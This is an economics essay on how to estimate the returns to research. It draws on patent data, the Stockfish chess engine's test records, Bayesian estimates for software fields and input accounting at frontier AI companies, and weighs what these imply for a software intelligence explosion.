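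### Do patents measure ideas?

A patent has to describe something new, and its owner thought it was worth the cost of applying. But companies keep many inventions secret, and patents vary enormously in value. Companies may also have started patenting smaller inventions or moved into fields where each patent takes less research.

To account for quality, Fort and colleagues counted both citations from other companies' patents and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts per research dollar ended above their starting levels. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then dropped sharply, so their trend depends heavily on the dates compared. This pattern would also be consistent with a β that is positive within each field, with new fields temporarily offsetting its effect.

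Fort and colleagues also argue that if patents had become trivial, their link with growth should have weakened. The argument is reasonable, but the link may not be causal, because companies that are already expanding may file more patents. A patent can also help a company grow by keeping competitors out of its market, in which case a stronger link between patents and sales would not mean that each patent contained a better idea.

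Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports another result from a 2025 draft of the study: the average patent now adds less to its owner's stock market value. Asterisk concludes that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but stock prices alone cannot distinguish this from the possibility that patents now contain smaller advances.

### What then explains slow growth

If ideas are as easy to find as ever, something else must be holding growth back. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to a decline in allocative efficiency, the extent to which more productive companies win market share from less productive ones. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within companies kept growing at its old rate while less productive companies gained share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the change to lagging companies failing to catch up with the leaders.

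Ando and colleagues emphasise obsolescence instead, since knowledge that loses its value sooner adds less to the stock. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) suggest a way to test these ideas. If research has become harder, growth should have slowed across companies and industries, perhaps most where research is most intensive. A slowdown concentrated in a few groups would suggest a different cause.

These explanations could account for the slowdown since the early 2000s, but they are less plausible for the longer period since the 1930s. Economy-wide research effort has risen 23-fold in that time, so if research productivity had stayed constant, worsening markets would have had to cancel a 23-fold increase in growth, which is not believable. Over the shorter period that Fort and colleagues study, worsening markets would have had to cancel roughly a tripling of growth, which is less extreme but still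 much more than the slowdown itself.

The dispute matters for what AI could do for the economy. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, then adding a large number of AI researchers is exactly the right remedy. If the constraint lies in how markets adopt ideas, adding researchers would help less. The software feedback loop depends less on markets, because an AI company can use its improved software in its own research before any customer buys it.

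### Revenue at AI companies

An estimate of r from AI companies' accounts would face the same selection problems. The few companies with usable data are those that succeeded. They started small, so their research effort has probably grown faster than the whole field's, as Intel's did in chips. That faster growth makes the estimate of r too low. Leaving out companies whose research led nowhere makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

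Revenue is also a poor proxy for the level of technology. Suppose a company doubles its research effort and thereby doubles the work its software does per unit of computing, so r is 1. If its competitors do the same, competition might halve the price of that work. The company's revenue would then halve if customers bought as much as before and double if they bought four times as much, even though the software improved equally in both cases.

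Some of the benefit never reaches the company's accounts. Fort and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which raises workers' productivity in many other companies and industries. A company's valuation is even further removed from research, because it depends on the profits investors expect. It can rise because a competitor fails, even if the company's software hasn't improved.

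## Chess engines and other software

Researchers can measure software progress more directly than by looking at a company's revenue, because old programs still run and can be compared with new ones. If a new chess program needs a tenth of the computing time to play as well as an old one, its algorithms are ten times as efficient. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues used measurements like this to estimate the returns to software research, studying the chess engine Stockfish in detail and four other kinds of software more roughly. Several later estimates for AI build on their work. For Stockfish, one statistical method gives an r of 2.4 and another gives 0.8 on the same data.

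### Four ways to estimate r

The growth-rate ratio equals r under steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works without steady growth if research effort keeps rising and λ is large. To see why it can mislead when λ is small, we can rewrite the Jones equation as a running total:

increase in A^β over a period = β · θ · (sum of I^λ over the period)

Research effort adds to A^β whether or not the effort is growing. A project with the same ten programmers every year keeps improving, so dividing its output growth by its input growth means dividing by zero. When λ is large, most of the total comes from recent effort and the technology level follows current effort closely, whereas the early years still make up much of the total if λ is small.

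Log-linear regression uses the ups and downs of the data as well as the averages. It splits the record into short intervals and uses the logarithmic form of the Jones equation from the cointegration tests, in which the logarithm of A's growth rate depends on log A and log I. Ordinary regression then estimates β and λ. The intervals have to be short enough that effort barely changes within them, but A also has to rise in every interval, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. This requirement ruled out the method for US productivity. Like the growth-rate ratio, the method cannot separate λ from β if both series follow smooth exponential curves.

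Maximum likelihood, the third method, adds randomness to the running total. Each unit of effort produces a random amount of progress, and a month with twice the I^λ counts as two months of research. The method estimates β, λ and the spread of the randomness by finding the values that make the observed record most probable. With plenty of data and a good model of the randomness, it is the most accurate of the four methods.

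If a model describes the luck in research badly, more data may not bring its estimates closer to the truth. For example, if it assumes luck follows a bell curve, sudden leaps are practically impossible, and a series that contains one can distort the estimated exponents. Erdil and colleagues report that a subtler choice, whether simultaneous research efforts succeed independently or share the same luck, also changes β, λ and r substantially.

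Bayesian estimation is used in fields with almost no data. It begins with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible in advance, and gives more weight to the values that would have made the observed progress likely. Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior, in which β and λ each have a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. As a result, r also has a median of 1, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

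Even one average growth rate narrows that range a great deal, but it cannot show whether the Jones equation fits the field at all. The prior also still affects the estimate. Erdil and colleagues had to specify how fast a field would typically progress at first, and when actual progress was much slower, their method attributed part of the shortfall to diminishing returns. With enough data, the prior stops mattering and the estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate.

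### The Stockfish record

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine and one of the strongest in the world. Volunteers propose changes to it, and others lend computers to Fishtest, a system that plays games to check whether each change helps. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day. They date the series from 2013 to 2024, but they downloaded the data in July 2023, so it covers about ten years.

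For output, they used 255 measurements of Stockfish's Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64% against an opponent. They converted Elo into efficiency with a rule for how much stronger Stockfish becomes when it has more time to think:

efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 Elo is therefore equivalent to doubling computing power. According to the release notes for Stockfish 14, the engine gained about 80 Elo a year in the five years to 2021. By this rule, its efficiency grew by 56% a year, measured logarithmically, which is close to the 55% that Erdil and colleagues report for the whole period.

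Stockfish's record has one large jump, in 2020. The engine used to evaluate positions with rules handwritten by experts, but that year it adopted NNUE, a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* puts the immediate gain at more than 80 Elo, or about a 1.75-fold gain in efficiency. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the same sharp rise in that August's regression tests of 40,000 games each. Erdil and colleagues therefore allowed for rare upward jumps when describing the luck in Stockfish's progress.

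The maximum-likelihood estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. These imply that doubling the number of tests in a year increases that year's progress by about 31%, and that once the engine is twice as efficient, the same number of tests produces only 72% as much progress. The ratio of the exponents, r, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the data do not exclude an r above 1.

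The Stockfish data give a p-value of 0.004 for the hypothesis that λ = 0, which the US productivity data could not exclude. Erdil and colleagues also fitted versions of the model with and without research effort to the first 80% of the measurements and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with research effort, which they consider only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% split so that the data used for fitting would include the 2020 jump.

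An r of 0.8 is below the threshold for acceleration, but with exponents this small, progress would slow very gradually. If research effort rose in proportion to the engine's efficiency and had no other source of growth, each doubling would take 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the next would take about 1.8 times as long as the first.

### Why the growth-rate ratio is three times as high

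Tests per day grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the ratio of efficiency growth to test growth is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues give this ratio as an example of how the simple method can mislead.

A rough calculation with the fitted exponents shows where the difference comes from. Over ten years, growth of 23% a year multiplies the number of tests by ten, and growth of 55% a year multiplies efficiency by about 245. If the number of tests had stayed at its initial level, the running total of tests would still have grown enough to multiply efficiency by about 97. The tenfold rise in testing therefore accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.5, whereas using the growth-rate ratio attributes the whole 245-fold gain to it.

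In this calculation, Stockfish's efficiency grows very fast at first and then slows. The size of the error depends on that slowdown. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth-rate ratio = r + (rate at which A's growth is slowing) / (β · growth of I)

On the smooth path that fits the ten-year totals, efficiency grows by about 164% a year at the start and 30% at the end, so its growth rate falls by about 17% a year. The second term is then 0.17/(0.48 × 0.23), or about 1.6, which is the difference between 0.8 and 2.4. Real progress was less smooth than this. The formula also shows that the simple method is safe when efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues, whose growth-rate ratio for frontier AI is about 1, defend the method by arguing that past algorithmic progress has been steady.

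The 2020 jump explains little of the gap. At its average rate of improvement, Stockfish gained nearly 800 Elo over the period, and the neural network's immediate benefit was about a tenth of that. Excluding the jump would lower the growth-rate ratio only to about 2.2.

### What software makes easier to measure

Rerunning old programs avoids many of the problems of measuring progress in crops, drugs and companies. Weather doesn't affect the results, and researchers don't have to wait years for a clinical trial. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026), each new version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against Stockfish 14, which is enough to measure the difference in strength to within a few Elo.

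Converting strength into efficiency is harder, and the exact conversion rate matters because we want to compare r with 1. If a doubling of computing power were worth 82 Elo instead of 99, the same data would give an r of 1. Erdil and colleagues chose their conversion rule on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor and applied it to the whole period. But extra computing power tends to add less Elo as engines get stronger and more games end in draws. Accounting for this would increase the estimate of Stockfish's efficiency growth in later years, and so raise r.

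Estimates of chess engine progress can depend on whether the engines run on old or modern hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, both run on the old engine's hardware, and the new engine gets less and less computing power until it no longer wins. In the second, both run on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more and more computing power until it catches up. In the article's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, a 100-fold gain, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the modern hardware's computing power, a 10,000-fold gain. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, the second match gives twice the r for the same research.

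Stockfish has no payroll, so its research input can't be measured by dividing a research budget by a wage. According to the notes for Stockfish 17.1, its community contributes expertise, time and computing resources. By Stockfish 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. Counting tests avoids having to choose a deflator but leaves out the hours people spend thinking of ideas. It also counts free hardware gains as research effort, because volunteers who replace their old computers with faster ones can complete more tests.

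Tests may also have become larger. An improvement half as big takes about four times as many games to distinguish from luck, so each test needs more computing power as the remaining improvements shrink. If tests did become larger, the computing power used grew faster than the number of tests, and r measured per unit of computing power is lower than 0.8.

Stockfish also borrowed from other projects. Programmers first used NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess, and the Leela Chess Zero project supplied billions of evaluated positions for training Stockfish 14's network. According to the release notes, using these combined data was essential to its progress. Stockfish 18 made it possible to train on over 100 billion positions from Leela. Fishtest's count leaves out the computing used for Leela and for training Stockfish's own networks. Both inputs grew from nothing during the period, so omitting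 them understates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too high.

Finally, effort may respond to progress. If volunteers lend more computers when the project is going well, the estimate of λ will be too high, because part of the correlation between testing and progress will come from progress attracting more testing. If they test more when progress has stalled, the estimate will be too low. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the amount of testing for reasons unrelated to progress, which would have let them isolate the effect of testing, but found nothing suitable. One example would be a company lending its idle servers to Fishtest for a few months and then withdrawing them.

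### Four other kinds of software

For the four fields other than chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field, so they used Bayesian estimation. They measured research effort by the number of different authors who published on the subject each year, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. Two of the fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, belong to AI. The other two, SAT solvers and linear programming, are older. SAT solvers work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as limited budgets.

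| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | Growth-rate ratio | Bayesian median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
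| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The growth in authors can be calculated from the doubling times and the growth-rate ratios. For linear programming, the Bayesian median estimate is 1.08, barely above the threshold. Some later accounts instead give the estimate as 1.51, which is the growth-rate ratio.

All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes none of these results as statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The doubling time used for SAT solvers is inferred only from a statement in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for hardware. The interval allows for uncertainty in the exponents but not for an error in this inference.

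The computer vision result also depends on whose measurements we use. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computing needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. With that rate and the same growth in the number of authors, the growth-rate ratio falls from 1.45 to about 0.8.

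Selection matters here too, because researchers mostly measure progress in fields that have made some. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found essentially no efficiency gains on very large problems in close to half of the algorithm families. If people kept working on those problems, r for them was close to zero. In about a quarter of the families, efficiency doubled in under a year on average, so "software" is too broad to have a single r.

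Ho and Whitfill (2025) later applied the same Bayesian method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using published papers to measure effort. Their central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and its 90% interval was entirely above 1. They put little trust in the result because the output was again a single growth rate and papers are a poor proxy for effort.

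Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) draws heavily on the estimates from 2024. It adjusts them for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming more capable, and uses a median r of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because its forecasts depend on the original study, they share much of its uncertainty, and agreement between the two is weak evidence for either.

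### Narrow and broad counts of researchers

For chess, one could count only the people working on leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrow count often grows much faster in a new field, as Intel's research did in the early chip industry. Suppose that over ten years, the number of people working on leading engines rises from 10 to 100, while the number working on all game programs rises from 1,000 to 2,000. If engines become 100 times as efficient, the results are:

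| Researchers counted | Rise in effort | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leading engines only | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| All game programs | 2-fold | 6.6 |

The narrow count misses people outside the leading projects who contributed ideas, such as the shogi programmers behind NNUE, while the broad count includes many people whose work never helped a chess engine. The best count would weight people by how much their work contributes to chess, and its growth rate could fall anywhere between the growth rates of the other two. The gap between those two rates should shrink as a field matures, because a group that has become a large part of its field cannot keep growing much faster than the whole.

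The computer vision estimate counts an author only if OpenAlex labels one of their papers as both computer vision and deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks. Deep learning was still a small field in 2012, which helps explain why the number of authors grew by 64% a year. If the number of all computer vision authors had grown by 15% a year, for example, counting all of them would have given a growth-rate ratio of about 6.

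For language models, Ho and Whitfill expect broader counts to raise r because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. They mention residual connections, a technique that helps very deep networks learn. It came to language models from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. But academics often can't test their ideas at the scale of the largest models, so perhaps few of those ideas help the leading companies, which would make the narrow count more accurate.

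Even if a broad count gives a high r, one company may not get the same returns by expanding alone. If outsiders do half of the relevant research, a company that doubles its own staff raises total effort by only 50%. With an r of 2, the technology then improves 2.25-fold in the long run instead of fourfold.

### Chess as a stand-in for AI research

Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other four fields because the Stockfish data are the best, and it calls the result weak evidence against accelerating progress. The quality of the data is a good reason to trust the estimate for chess, but it gives little evidence of how closely chess resembles AI research.

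Chess engine research resembles AI research in some ways. Progress in both comes from many small improvements and an occasional large one, and researchers in both use much of their computing power for experiments. Stockfish's developers also use the engine itself in their research, to play the test games and to evaluate billions of positions on which they train new networks.

A chess engine has one task and an unambiguous score, and its developers can test most ideas quickly on ordinary processors. AI companies care about many abilities, some of which are hard to score, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in one that takes months to train. Slow and expensive tests could make the returns to AI research lower than the returns to chess engine research. However, AI researchers can change a system's data, training method and goals, so they may have more ways to improve it than chess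 engine developers do.

The input series is a more serious obstacle because the Stockfish estimate measures the returns to running more tests, and a test needs both an idea and computing power. If Fishtest's computers are already fully occupied, a thousand automated programmers could propose better changes but could not run more tests of the same size. The estimated r therefore does not measure the benefit of better ideas alone.

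In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data from four leading developers between 2014 and 2024. In one of their models, labour can replace experimental compute fairly easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without more computing power.

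Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets to see how much progress each group makes. A version of this experiment would be relatively cheap to try with Stockfish. Its developers could let AI agents propose unlimited changes while holding Fishtest's computing power fixed, then compare the Elo gain with that from an equal period of human proposals. The result would apply only to chess, but it would separate the value of more ideas from the value of more tests, which the historical record does not.

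## Measuring research input at frontier AI companies

Counting tests worked for Stockfish because a single system ran them all. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for researchers, experimental compute, and increasingly computing to run AI systems as researchers. Estimating r requires combining these inputs into a single measure of effort, but the companies publish little about any of them. Current estimates of r for AI range from a little below 1 to almost 2, and much of the spread comes from how forecasters measure effort.

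### Current estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated values of r both above and below the threshold of 1. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Both had grown very fast, and this measure implies an r of only about 0.96 for language models.

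Chan and colleagues use the estimates from papers to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three fields, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This result depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies that year's progress by 2.6, and Ho and Whitfill regard values above 1 as unrealistic. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months.

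Forethought argued in March 2025 that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Five months later, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more detailed estimate for Forethought. They started from the computer-vision value of about 1.4 and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | Multiplier | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
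| Improvements made after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stays fixed | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The multiplier of 2 compares a more capable model with extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which amounts to setting η = 2, where η measures how strongly research effort responds to the technology level. Their final figure is therefore closer to r · η than to r alone. If doubling training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, the same calculation would give 0.6.

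The other multipliers are also uncertain. The 0.56 comes from replacing a nine-month doubling time for image-recognition efficiency with OpenAI's slower estimate of 16 months. The 0.7 is based on the assumption that r falls by 10% with each tenfold improvement in software. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences their results, and put the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 60%.

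Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be both tripling each year, so r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1. The efficiency figure is disputed, and other estimates they list range from 2.5-fold a year for the main training stage at frontier scale to tenfold for the whole development process. If effort triples each year, r is 0.83 with the low estimate and 2.1 with the high one.

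In their model, r is one of three factors that decide whether progress accelerates. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The condition is

r · (proportional rise in research effort per index point) · 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. With r = 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points. That works out at 9% per point, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain per point has probably been rising. With an r of 1.8 or more, however, 9% would have been enough. The estimate of 1.9 from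 language-model papers would therefore reverse their conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues' r is the return to expanding all research inputs together, while Chan and colleagues want the return to expanding labour alone, which is lower. If computing stayed fixed and had the two-thirds weight Ho and Whitfill give it, their 0.96 would fall to about 0.3.

### Weighting people, chips and AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as a weighted average:

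growth of I = S(staff) · (growth of staff) + S(experiments) · (growth of experimental compute) + S(inference) · (growth of AI inference)

Each S is an input's share of research spending. AI inference means the computing used to run AI systems while they do research. Using these shares as weights makes sense if companies get as much research as they can for their money.

Suppose a company spends $400 million on staff and $600 million on experimental compute. If the last million dollars spent on compute contributed more than the last million spent on staff, the company would gain by moving money from staff to compute until the two contributed equally. If its spending is already balanced in this way, 1% more compute ($6 million) contributes 1.5 times as much as 1% more staff ($4 million). If raising both inputs by 1% raises research effort by 1%, compute must supply 0.6 percentage points of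 that increase and staff 0.4, which matches their 60% and 40% shares of spending.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let X be the quantity of an input and p its price. A company that minimises its costs chooses inputs so that

p = μ · ∂I/∂X

where μ is the same for every input. Spending on the input, p · X, is then proportional to (∂I/∂X) · X. If doubling every input doubles effort, these terms add up to I across all inputs, which gives

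spending share of X = (∂I/∂X) · X/I

The right-hand side is the percentage by which effort rises when the input rises by 1%. We can safely assume that doubling every input doubles effort, because λ separately determines how much progress the extra effort brings.

The assumption that companies minimise costs is less reliable for AI. If a company can't get as many chips as it wants at the price it pays, another million dollars of compute would be worth more to it than another million dollars of staff, so weighting inputs by their share of spending undervalues compute. Companies may also buy chips years before they need them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even if a company chooses its inputs badly, its spending shares still show what it believes each input is worth.

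The available data leave large gaps:

| Input | Growth | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2- to 3-fold a year at frontier companies | One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models |
| Experimental compute | World stock of AI chips up about 3.3-fold a year | Unknown, though it was about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 |
| AI inference | No regular figures | Unknown |

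The staff figures cover whole companies, including sales and office staff, and the chip figure covers the whole world, including computing that serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues treat staff and experimental compute as both tripling, and assume that spending on AI inference was still small. When all the inputs that matter grow at the same rate, their average growth rate doesn't depend on their shares, so the shares aren't needed to calculate r.

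When compute and staff grow at different rates, the growth of research input depends on each one's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold (logarithmic rates of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1). OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including stock compensation and a wider range of research costs, raises that share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67%.

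Other researchers have used much lower weights. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked at how much of the value that US research organisations produce goes to their employees. They inferred a weight of 0.20 for capital, which in their model means computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model with a weight of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour. Applied to Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, the different weights give:

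| Weight on compute | Growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 |

The weight of 0.20 is hard to defend for a frontier AI company, which spends far more on computing than a typical laboratory. Varying the weight across its whole range changes r by only about a quarter, less than the disagreement over efficiency growth changes it. The choice still matters because r crosses 1 at a weight of about 0.56, close to the weight implied by the simplest reading of OpenAI's budget.

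The weighted average also leaves out improvements in the AI systems that do research. Later in their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat each extra index point as equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Suppose AI inference takes 5% of research spending, capabilities rise by 12 points a year, and each point is equivalent to 20% more AI researchers. Better AI then adds 0.05 × 0.20 × 12 = 0.12 to the annual log growth of effort. If effort otherwise tripled each year, an estimate of r = 1 would fall to 0.90. The omission made little difference when companies spent almost nothing on AI inference for research, but it will matter more as that spending grows.

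### A price index for AI research

If a company published only its total research spending, one could estimate the growth of effort by subtracting the growth of input prices:

growth of I = (growth of spending) − (growth of input prices)

Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard deflator fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. Suppose a company's spending and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. Half the budget goes to compute, wages rise by 10% a year, and compute prices fall by 30% a year. In annual logarithmic rates, spending and efficiency both grow by 1.10, wages grow by 0.095, and compute prices fall by 0.357.

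With wages as the deflator:

r = 1.10 / (1.10 − 0.095) ≈ 1.10

An index that gives wages and compute prices equal weight falls by 0.131 a year, so

r = 1.10 / (1.10 + 0.131) ≈ 0.89

Each year the company can afford 2.7 times as many staff and 4.3 times as much computing. The wage deflator treats the whole budget as spending on staff, so it misses most of the growth in computing. Research effort grows 3.4-fold by the mixed index. Two forecasters with identical accounts would place this company on opposite sides of the threshold.

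The wage method is reasonable when equipment gets cheaper relative to wages by 1% or 2% a year, but in this example computing gets 36% cheaper.

The result also depends on compute's share of spending. A larger share lowers r because it makes the average price of inputs fall faster. When spending and efficiency grow at the same rate, r is 1 if average input prices are constant, which here requires a compute share of 21%. With a share of two-thirds, r is 0.84. Faster wage growth raises r. If wages rose by 40% a year and half the budget still went to compute, rising wages would almost offset falling compute prices, and r would be 0.99.

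Finding the right price for each input is also difficult. An hour on a new chip might cost twice as much as an hour on an old one and deliver four times as much computation. The price per hour has then doubled, but the price per calculation has halved. The price per calculation is the better deflator if experiments can use all the extra computation. If slow memory or slow connections between chips hold the experiments back, the true price has fallen by less than half.

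AI companies pay staff in shares as well as salaries, so when a company's valuation rises, the same researcher may appear to cost much more without doing any more research. But if the company pays more because it has hired better researchers, part of the increase is a rise in research effort, and a deflator based on average pay would remove it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart using only total staff costs, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their annual research spending with a deflator that the companies construct themselves.

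### Whose research to count

The calculation that gives r = 1 combines staff figures for frontier companies, a chip figure for the whole world, and an efficiency trend for language models in general. Chan and colleagues note that, as with chess engines, drawing the boundary too narrowly or too broadly can bias r in either direction.

Ho and Whitfill expect that counting universities and open research would raise r, partly because private companies own a rising share of the large computing clusters and universities produce a falling share of notable models. Suppose that a company's own effort triples each year, while outside research supplies 30% of the relevant effort and grows by 35%. In logarithmic rates, total effort grows by

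0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.86

If efficiency triples, r is 1.10/0.86, or about 1.3, compared with 1 for the company's effort alone.

If the company automated its research, however, it would expand only its own 70% of the total. If outside research did not grow in response, the relevant figure for the feedback loop would be 0.7 × 1.28, or about 0.9. Ignoring outside research therefore makes r look too low, but it also makes one company's feedback loop look too strong, because it attributes to the company progress that others helped to produce. The feedback loop would be stronger if outside researchers also used the company's AI and published their findings.

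Adding up research input across frontier companies raises a different problem, because they keep many results secret and may duplicate each other's work. If three companies each spend $100 million discovering the same training method, the industry has spent $300 million but gained only one method. This duplication lowers λ for the industry as a whole. Conversely, if a company quickly learns its rivals' methods, its own accounts understate the research behind its models.

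The boundary also affects the output series. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares capability trends at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The trend for the best model from any company shows only one clear doubling, because OpenAI led for a time after its speed-up and Anthropic later caught up.

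Dividing the industry's best results by one company's inputs could therefore credit that company with progress it had not yet made. OpenAI's inputs would match the frontier trend fairly well for 2025, but Anthropic's would not until late in the year. It is safest to use the same company's output and inputs, and to account separately for what it learned from others.

Data is another input that the usual measures leave out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, data supplied about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. These experiments used far less compute than training a frontier model and tested public methods, so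 the proportions inside companies may differ.

How to count an improvement in data depends on where it came from. A better way to filter web pages is a result of research, and its cost is already included in the staff and computing figures. But payments to outside experts for writing thousands of worked solutions are an extra input. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what companies spend on data. If this spending has grown faster than the rest of the research budget, leaving it out understates the growth in research effort and overstates r.

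### When growth is no longer steady

All of the growth-rate ratios above assume that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time shows what happens otherwise:

d(log growth of A)/dt = λ · (growth of I) − β · (growth of A)

The left-hand side is zero under steady growth. The growth-rate ratio is below r if efficiency growth is still rising in response to faster growth in effort, and above r if efficiency growth is falling back after an unusually productive period.

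Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and efficiency and effort both triple each year. The table shows the growth-rate ratio after each of two sudden changes. In the first, effort starts to grow ninefold a year. In the second, effort keeps tripling, but a new method doubles the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by raising θ.

| Years after the change | Ratio after effort speeds up | Ratio after a new method |
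|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The true r is 1 throughout. Correcting the ratio for changing growth requires knowing β, which cannot be determined from smooth historical data. A value of r measured during 2026 could therefore be far above or below its long-run value.

There is good evidence that research inputs are changing quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure but keep their assumption that effort triples, because they don't know the spending shares and their efficiency estimate dates from 2024. Their assumption is reasonable for the earlier period but not very informative about the present one.

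A 100-fold rise in AI inference's share of research spending may raise total research effort only modestly. The share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Suppose it rose from 0.1% to 10% over the six months while the other inputs kept tripling each year and prices stayed constant. Total effort would then grow 1.92-fold over that period instead of 1.73-fold. Its annual logarithmic growth would rise from 1.10 to about 1.31, and the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth would fall from 1 to 0.84 if efficiency growth had not yet responded.

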